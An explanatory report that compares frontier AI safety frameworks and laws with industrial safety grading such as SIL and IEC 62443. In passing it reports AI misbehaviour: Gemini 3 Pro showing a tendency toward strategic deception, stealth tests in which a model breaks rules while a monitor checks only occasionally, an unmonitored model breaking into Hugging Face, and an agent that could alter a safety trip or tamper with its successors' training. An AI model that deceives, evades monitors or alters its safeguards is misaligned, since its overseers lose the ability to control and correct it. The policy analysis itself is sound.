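OpenAI has published guidelines for part of what the revision should cover. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction by replacing fixed lists of future safeguards with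 safety arguments.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes AI training safety guidelines") describes the proposed procedure. The safety case must cover how the developers train the model to behave well, how they isolate it and how they monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and presents both in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, read the safety case, and any of them can veto the run.

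The veto gives these reviewers more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The dissenting report is also useful, since someone assigned to write one might have caught the design flaw in the Cambrian line's signalling. However, all of these people may work for OpenAI, whereas a railway assessor must be independent of the organisation that built the software. The guidelines partly compensate by giving auditors enough access to verify the case.

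Once training has started, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI should also have a plan ready for pausing every run that relies on a given safety case if somebody discovers a flaw that could invalidate that case, such as a new way out of the isolated environment. Senior managers' performance reviews should reflect how well they handle the safety case and any incidents. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them. On the day it published the guidelines, it announced a new pause in training its latest models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

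### A proposal for shared thresholds

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company proposed safety standards that all leading developers would share. A company that stops development alone may lose ground to its competitors. They want limits, which would change over time, on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. At each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that the first check would cover how well people can monitor the model.

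OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

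Perplexity is easy to calculate, and its continuous scale has no maximum score for models to reach. But a comparison is fair only if all the models are tested on the same text and none was trained on it. Perplexity also measures general ability, while the Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a particular danger. Reinforcement learning could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is a good reason to use other tests as well.

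The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, dismissed it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair criticism of the draft, since a limit that can move and has no starting value does not yet restrict anyone. The idea of common thresholds is stronger, because if every developer had to pass the same check, OpenAI would have much less reason to use the clause about careless rivals. For this to work, developers would also have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause.

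## Google DeepMind's capability levels, and security graded by attacker

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no safeguards. For each CCL, the company recommends a security level that developers should apply to the model's weights. It takes these levels from RAND, which defined each one by the attacker it should stop. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, similarly grades protection by attacker.

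### Critical levels and tracked levels

The latest known version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets five CCLs:

| CCL | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to do the same | Level 2+ |
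| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, with the same result | Level 2+ |
| AI research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| AI research automation | Can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

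All five have "level 1" in their names and none has a level 2, so they are more a list of separate dangers than a graded scale.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, it would add ten expected deaths a year. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders can't tell whether ten expected deaths a year would qualify.

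Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of the model's surroundings). A model reaches the second TCL when the company cannot rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control.

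The second TCL succeeds an older CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines in almost the same way. That CCL was exploratory, and the company had not decided what risk it would accept from a model that reached it. The TCL has rules for accepting risk, although it sounds less serious. The old Level 2, for models that could undermine human control even while somebody monitored their outputs, has no direct successor.

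In one test of stealth, a model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, while another system makes occasional checks. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness. Outside testers also found that it had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did, a reason that will weaken as models get better at stealth.

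### Separate responses for release and for theft

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind treats deployment and security separately. It needs both because someone who stole a model could remove the safeguards trained into it and would run it outside Google's monitoring.

For deployment, the company has a procedure instead of a fixed list. Staff build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical capability level, they also write a safety case. An internal governance body must accept the result before release, and staff update the assessment if incidents occur later. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the procedure covers only external releases. For AI research and stealth, it also covers risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, because a model with bad goals could do damage before its external release.

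The number of people with access also affects the decision. Google first gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). These trusted partners received it without the usual cyber restrictions, and other customers were to get it later, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026).

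The security levels in the table are recommendations for the whole industry. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level for its own model if, for example, it protects the model at least as well as other companies protect similar ones, or if it decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Like OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, the first exception can let one company's weak protection justify another's.

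An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security level. It called the new governance section thin and objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. The governance section does not name the body that accepts the risk or describe who sits on it.

### Alarms below the level

Safeguards take time to build, so Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model is approaching a CCL. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

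The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve. Suppose scores on a test rise by 4 points a month, full assessments are five months apart, and safeguards take two months to build. A model could fall just short of the alert at one assessment and improve for seven months before its safeguards were ready. The alert must therefore be at least 4 × 7 = 28 points below the CCL. If the rate of improvement doubles, the margin must be 56 points, or the company must test more often. Google DeepMind says it may do either, but publishes no margin and no fixed interval. It makes a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version is materially more capable.

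The company can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL. Something similar happened with weapons in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold, and the company at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The company then revised its method to focus on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology tests. Expected harm is a better measure than test scores, but the lack of an alert is less reassuring when it follows a change in method, especially since Google DeepMind describes its own harm estimates as highly uncertain. The company kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

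### One level from threat to response

The cyber level is an example of the whole process. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to carrying out the final aim. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. More people can carry out an attack if it becomes much cheaper.

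The staff then identified four skills that such attacks need: scouting, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. They worked with an outside company to write 50 challenges, 12 of them at a professional level of difficulty. The model could run commands, write programs and search the web. It had between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and passed if any attempt succeeded.

Counting a challenge as solved after one success is a cautious rule, because real attackers can also try again. But the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98 percent chance in 200.

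Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Two of the 11 solutions relied on unintended shortcuts, but the company counted both because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges without them. This result was above the alert threshold. The company also had a more realistic set of 13 challenges, each requiring a complete attack in several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the CCL and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

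The 13 failures are good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns help to attackers. A criminal group that can already scout a target and stay hidden may need the model only to build a tool, and Gemini 3 Pro did very well on single tasks of that kind. The company's experts made the final judgement, and the report does not give a score or cost saving that would have changed it.

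Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to trigger the alert. Gemini 3.1 Pro also triggered it, having improved further at cyber tasks while remaining below the CCL, according to the model card that ConductAtlas reproduces. When several models in a row trigger the alert, it does not show how much closer each one has come to the CCL.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the newer model's risks in the same domains. It reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

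### Five kinds of thief

RAND published its security levels for model weights in 2024. A developer at a given level should be able to stop most attempts by the matching attacker, whom RAND describes by approximate staff, time and budget for one operation:

| Security level | Attacker | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
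| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The security levels are cumulative, because a developer that can stop a state's routine operations should also be able to stop an amateur. Each step multiplies the attacker's budget by 10 or 100. SILs also rise by factors of ten, but they measure how rarely a safety function fails.

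Google DeepMind's Level 2+ lies between the second and third rows. It adds measures such as background checks, searches of the training data for signs of tampering, and a 24-hour response team to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Level 3 may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 may isolate the weights further and strengthen the data centre.

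Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at Level 2+ differ between dangers. For weapons, it argues that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. That is true of a novice acting alone, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them, giving the novice access. For cyberattacks, the company accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but still advises against a higher level because defenders can also use AI and stronger security would slow innovation. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard also leaves out some attackers, though defining a level by attackers at least makes it clear which ones are left out.

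RAND also lists concrete measures for each level, but Google DeepMind adopts only the goals. RAND warned against treating the measures as a complete standard. Without a fixed list, however, an auditor checking a claim of "Level 3" has to judge whether the security would stop a criminal syndicate, which is much harder than checking whether specific measures are in place.

### Target, capability and achievement in IEC 62443

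Factories and power stations faced the same problem earlier. Under IEC 62443, the owner divides a plant's control system into zones and chooses a security level for each. The four levels depend on the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, and each adds requirements. The last column shows the ones for people logging in:

| Level | Attacker | Requirement for logging in |
|---|---|---|
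| 1 | Someone who causes trouble casually or by accident | The system checks the identity of every user |
| 2 | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation | Each user has a separate identity |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems, moderate motivation | Two or more proofs of identity over untrusted networks |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation | Two or more proofs of identity over every network |

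An inspector can check whether these requirements are met without considering an attacker, but that check doesn't establish whether they would stop the attacker in the middle column. Similarly, nobody has shown that following the railway software tables produces the failure rates listed beside them.

The standard also distinguishes three kinds of level. The target level is what the owner decides a zone needs, the capability level is what a product can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level is what the installed system provides. A petrol depot might set a target of 3 for the zone containing its overfill trip and buy a controller capable of 3. If a contractor then connects the controller to the internet with a password shared by the whole team, the depot's achieved level for logging in is below 2.

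A 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant showed how large this difference can be. The attackers put malicious software on the plant's safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but somebody had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. The attack was discovered after the controllers shut the plant down.

In these terms, Google DeepMind's recommended levels are targets. Its framework describes tests of Google's security, including staged break-ins, but doesn't commit the company to publishing the security level it has achieved for each model.

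### Why an attacker has no failure rate

The Saudi controllers were of a type certified for functions up to SIL 3, but that rating does not measure how often someone will sabotage them.

Suppose a tank's overfill trip fails on 1 demand in 100, and the ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in ten years. If the two failures are unrelated, engineers can multiply these figures and expect an overflow once in 1,000 years. An attacker can cause both failures together by disabling the trip and then overfilling the tank, so the multiplication no longer gives the frequency of an overflow. A second trip of the same model would reduce the accidental risk up to a hundredfold, but it would hardly slow down an attacker who knew a flaw in that model.

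Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones. A thief has more reason to try to steal a model as it becomes more capable, whereas a valve does not stick more often because the tank has become more valuable. If a company strengthens its network, the thief may bribe an employee instead. Twenty failed break-ins by hired testers would put an upper limit of about 14 percent on the success rate if real attackers were a random sample of the same people using the same methods. But real attackers are not such a sample, and one may succeed with a method that none of the testers knew.

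Probability still plays some part in security. Meeting one of RAND's levels means only that an attack will probably fail. Insurers can estimate the frequency of untargeted attacks, such as fraudulent emails sent to millions of people, because such attacks are common. But rare, deliberate thefts of a model's weights have no stable rate to estimate.

Security is graded by the kind of attacker the defences are meant to stop. The developer considers who would gain from stealing the model and what they could spend, then builds defences and hires people to attack them with similar means. The results support a claim about which attackers the defences can stop, but not about how often such attackers will try. Someone still has to decide which attackers are worth the expense of stopping, just as someone has to set the tolerable frequency of accidents for a refinery.

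A claim to meet a security level can also go out of date. If AI tools cut the cost of a particular theft from $100,000 to $10,000, one professional hacker can afford an operation that once needed a criminal syndicate's budget. A data centre that met SL2 last year may then no longer meet it, even though its defences haven't changed.

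## Tiers in law and in government proposals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own thresholds and judge their own models. The European Union and California now oversee this process for the most capable models, but let developers set the thresholds. Several American proposals would have government agencies set the levels, and some would let officials block a model.

### Two ways of grading in the EU's AI Act

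The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades most AI by its use. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and treats others as high-risk, including ranking job applicants and deciding who gets credit. For chatbots, it mainly requires that users be told they are talking to a machine, and it places few requirements on most other systems.

Lawmakers defined these classes, and the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. A provider may argue that its recruitment software is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, such as converting applications to a common format. The provider must document its reasons, and a national authority that disagrees can make it follow the high-risk rules.

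Grading by use is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer cannot know all its uses in advance. The Act therefore has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model is in this category if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of weights times the number of words or word-parts in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion word-parts would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

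A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and an auditor can check it. But it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a developer could use an eighth of the threshold amount to train a model as capable and dangerous as one at the threshold.

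The threshold can also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice under the Act, assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider ones based on capability. A provider can contest the presumption for its own model, but the Commission decides, and it can also add a model below the threshold to the category.

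### Tiers under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four dangers in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The provider must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

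Suppose a company sets its cyber tiers at 10, 40 and 80 percent of a fixed set of realistic attacks, and its new model completes 30 percent. The Code requires a safety margin because the model may improve after the test, the testers may have missed some abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards. With a margin of 15 points, the company would place the model in the 40 percent tier. A rival that set its second tier at 60 percent and its margin at 5 points would place the same model one tier lower. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so both companies could defend their choices.

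The Code requires a provider to define a tier that its models have not reached. Astra, for example, has reached the highest cyber threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a provider in that position has to define another tier above it.

A provider may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before the model goes on the market, the provider sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a company might write that its justification would fail if a known jailbreak gave reliable help with weapons. If somebody then publishes such a jailbreak, the AI Office can cite the company's own report to show that the justification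 no longer holds.

The Code exempts providers from its security requirements for any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption resembles OpenAI's clause on careless rivals. It makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But it also means that when one company publishes a model's weights, the Code can require less security for every less capable model.

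The provider grades its own model, but the European Commission can override the provider's decision to release it. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has no tiers of its own, so in a dispute it would have to argue that the provider's tiers, or the way the provider applied them, were inadequate.

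### California: binding promises, but no common thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects model weights. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. That threshold is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but neither definition specifies a tolerable frequency.

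Developers set the thresholds themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. Acting too early could lock in rules that do not work, while acting too late could expose people to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later.

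SB 53 allows one developer to promise extra safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon, and another to promise them only once the chance rises tenfold. If each releases a model that triples the chance, without extra safeguards, only the first has broken the law. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from that developer, but cannot give either model a different grade or block its release.

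This makes a company's promises more credible but also gives the company a reason to keep them few and vague. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail to require, and the law's value depends heavily on that decision.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, both as its framework under the Californian law and as its public summary under the European Code.

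### A proposal for a federal hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short, unsigned American proposal, would take control of capability thresholds away from developers. Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona made a similar case in late November, comparing AI with nuclear weapons and calling for independent examiners inside AI companies.

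Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

This scale is based on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. A facility's category depends mainly on how much radioactive material it holds and how far the harm from an accident could spread. Two competent inspectors weighing the same plutonium should get nearly the same answer. An AI model's abilities are harder to measure, because the result depends on the testers' skill and on how many attempts they allow. The agencies would need to standardise the tests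 as well as the levels, and the proposal does not explain how.

Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development whether the safeguards match each model's risk. An examiner at OpenAI could have asked why nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. A resident examiner could also run the tests, unlike the Cambrian line's assessor, who relied on somebody else's review. The proposal does not specify whether an examiner who disagreed with a company could stop a release.

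The proposal also has separate rules for military and intelligence AI. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and undergo independent testing before deployment, and could be liable for harm if they knowingly concealed a serious danger.

### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress are more explicit about blocking a release. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government stop dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They differ in how much they leave to the developer:

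| Bill | Main requirement | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models need approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

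The SAFE AI Act is closest to the hazard-scale proposal. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which none of the tiers discussed so far would do. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately.

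The FRONTIER Act depends more on the verifiers' judgement. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version, in which the government licenses the verifiers and each very large developer must retain one. The verifier assesses whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, so the scheme depends heavily on how willing the government is to revoke licences.

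Until Congress acts, the main federal commitments are voluntary. Under their accord with the White House, leading developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

### Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes tiers based on how many of three properties a system has to a high degree. The properties are autonomy (carrying out long tasks without much supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching human experts at what the system does best). The tiers are not based on a particular danger, such as a biological weapon.

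| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT2 | Two | Registration | Authorities approve an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| RT3 | All three | Authorities approve a safety plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including that people can control it |
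| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition at RT4 would last until countries agreed to lift it. The training limit is 100 times the EU's threshold. At lower tiers, the developer submits the evidence, but an authority in every country where people can use the system must accept it. This gives governments much more control than the European Code does.

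RT2 is also the closest of these AI schemes to a SIL, because an authority would set a limit on risk and the developer would have to show that the system stays below it. The institute compares this with the approval of nuclear power plants. But engineers can use failure rates for pumps and valves to estimate a plant's risk, while nobody has comparable figures for how often a general-purpose model will help somebody cause a disaster.

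Counting properties can put harmless and dangerous systems in the same tier. A chess program that beats every human is strong in intelligence, so it belongs in RT1 and needs an audit in every country, even if it is harmless. A narrow program with expert-level skill at designing dangerous viruses could also be in RT1, although it might help to kill millions of people. The count indicates how hard a system may be to control, but it is a poor guide to misuse or the worst harm the system could cause.

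Requiring proof at RT3 would amount to a ban for now. Railway engineers can prove that a program matches a precise specification, but nobody has written such a specification for "remains under human control" that covers everything a general-purpose model might do. The institute hopes that AI will learn to write programs together with proofs about them, and these programs could replace neural networks that nobody can verify. That might work for a program with a well-defined task, but it is much harder to see how it would work for an agent that must deal with people and other software.

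### Whether governments should fix the levels

How much risk the public should bear is partly a political question, and AI developers now decide it for people who may never use their products. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes rough limits for the risk to workers and their neighbours. For AI, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists definitions of harms and acceptable risks, independent verification and a power to stop among the gaps in British regulation.

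Levels set by government would also make it harder for a company to relax a rule just before it applies, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 security standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. Common levels could also help developers. Five senators, including Kelly, asked the administration for a standardised framework to replace case-by-case decisions, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand.

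The practical objection is that officials might have to set levels before anyone knows how to measure them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews one plan for a federal framework and points out that it relies on evaluation methods, metrics for loss of control and certified assessors that do not yet exist. The paper expects building them to take years, so the hazard-scale proposal's six months looks very optimistic.

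Governments also change rules slowly. The European Code's drafters were already worried about the 10²⁵ threshold a year after the Act became law, whereas Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026 alone. But a company that can easily revise its rules can weaken them as well as improve them.

Another dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should decide. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. ARI and its allies want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

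The lack of good tests is a strong reason not to write exact scores into a statute, but it doesn't justify trusting a developer's grade, because if nobody can measure how likely a model is to escape control, the developer can't either. Slow legislation is a reason to let an agency revise the numbers, as the AI Act does. A government could also take the power to overrule developers before it has its own scale, and start by checking each model against the company's published thresholds. It would need staff who can run the tests themselves. The European Code's drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and a more active search for technical experts.

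## One AI agent in several uses

Most AI thresholds, whether set by a company or a government, apply to a model, while an industrial grade applies to a function in a particular place. To show what difference this makes, this section grades the use of the same AI agent, a large language model that can operate other software, in five places.

The exercise is an illustration, and all its failure rates are assumptions. The agent has the same weights in every use and acts without waiting for anyone unless stated otherwise. Each grade describes how dependable the agent would have to be, but at present probably nobody could build it to that grade, because there is no accepted set of methods for checking a large language model.

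### Four uses with a known hazard

In a chemical plant, the agent adjusts a reactor's temperature and feed. Suppose that overheating kills someone 1 time in 10 and that the company tolerates 0.00001 fatal accidents a year. With no other protection, the agent may overheat the reactor at most

0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year,

or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is SIL 3. If an operator has to approve every change and catches 9 bad ones in 10, the agent may be wrong ten times as often, and SIL 2 is enough.

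An independent trip that cuts off the feed makes a bigger difference, because the agent then counts as ordinary control equipment and needs no SIL. If the agent would overheat the reactor once in five years, the trip may fail on at most 0.00001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0005 of demands, so it needs SIL 3. The agent must also have no way of altering the trip, because unlike a stuck gauge, an agent on the same network might raise the trip's temperature limit while trying to increase output.

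On a railway, the agent turns engineers' notices into the file of temporary speed restrictions that a trackside computer sends to trains. Suppose this task's share of the tolerable hazard rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous errors an hour, which is in the SIL 4 range. At 500 restrictions a year, the agent may get at most about 1 in 11 million dangerously wrong. If a signaller compares every entry with the original notice and misses 1 error in 100, the agent's limit rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or about 1 restriction in 114,000, and it needs only SIL 2. The signaller must work from the original notice because, if the agent writes both the file and a summary for the signaller to check, one misreading can put the same mistake in both. Signallers on the Cambrian line similarly could not see an error from their screen, which showed restrictions that the trains never received.

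A conventional program could make the comparison instead. If the program missed only 1 error in 10,000, the agent's error limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too lenient for any SIL, but the program itself would need a high SIL.

In a car, the agent controls the speed. The worst event is again sudden acceleration at a crossing with people in front of the car, which is rated ASIL D. If the agent can only propose an increase and the driver must press a button to accept it, controllability might improve from C3 to C1. That lowers the total from 10 to 8, or ASIL B, provided the car maker can show that 99 percent of drivers would reject a dangerous proposal. Alternatively, a simple controller developed to ASIL D could keep the brakes on while the car is at a standstill, until the driver touches the pedal. Because the controller meets the whole requirement, quality management (QM) would be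 enough for the agent in this event. Sudden acceleration on a wet bend would need a separate limit.

In a hospital, the agent recommends doses of a strong painkiller, and a nurse enters them into a pump without checking. An overdose could kill, so the software is in class C. Adding a pharmacist who approves each dose but misses 1 in 1,000 bad ones would not lower the class, because the manufacturer has to assume that the software fails. That leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal dose, which this company does not accept.

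Suppose the pump has a mechanical valve that prevents an overdose and fails in 1 infusion in 100,000, a risk the company does accept. If the company considers the remaining risk, a dose too small to stop the pain, unacceptable, the software is in class B, because the injury is not serious. With both the valve and the pharmacist, the company might accept the remaining risk and put the software in class A.

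The table shows the agent's own grade in each case:

| Use | Acts alone | A person must approve | An independent barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor settings | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | No SIL |
| Speed restrictions for trains | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | No SIL |
| Car's speed | ASIL D | ASIL B | QM |
| Drug doses | Class C | Class C | Class B |
| Open access, no stated use | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade | Nothing to grade |

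The barriers move the strict requirement from the agent to a trip, a comparison program or a brake controller, which engineers know how to build and check. The reactor, the trains and the car remain as dangerous as before. The grades in the approval column are less reliable, because each depends on a guess about how carefully someone will read proposals after reviewing thousands of them.

### Open access with no stated use

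In the fifth use, the developer sells access to the agent through a programming interface, and customers can send it almost any request. A process engineer therefore has no accident to start from, a car engineer has no driving situation to rate, and a medical manufacturer has no patient. Even a chip maker who doesn't know which car will contain a chip assumes a use for it and writes the assumption down. If the agent took the strictest level of any function it might perform, every copy would need SIL 4, even one used only for translation, because some customer might connect the agent to a railway.

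A frontier safety framework does not need a stated use. Suppose tests show that the agent can significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. This finding concerns the model, so it is the same for the reactor, the railway, the car, the hospital and the open interface, but the danger differs greatly between them. The reactor's agent receives only instrument readings, and nobody can ask it about viruses without first breaking into the plant's systems. Anyone with a payment card can ask through the open interface, and companies wrote their frameworks largely with such users in mind.

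Applying the same safeguards in every use can even add a hazard. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1 harmless request in 10,000, perhaps because the reactor's data include the name of a toxic ingredient. A customer can rephrase a blocked question, but the reactor's agent makes a request every minute, so the classifier would block it about once a week, and the engineers would have to decide what the reactor does until the next answer arrives. If 1 block in 260 led to overheating, blocks alone would overheat the reactor about once every five years.

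The sabotage threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does depend partly on use. The policy lists it under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and whether a system meets it depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and how much it can access. The agent might meet this threshold inside an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not in the hospital. Anthropic expects the threshold to become relevant to governments and other high-stakes users later.

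### Anthropic's tiers for security work

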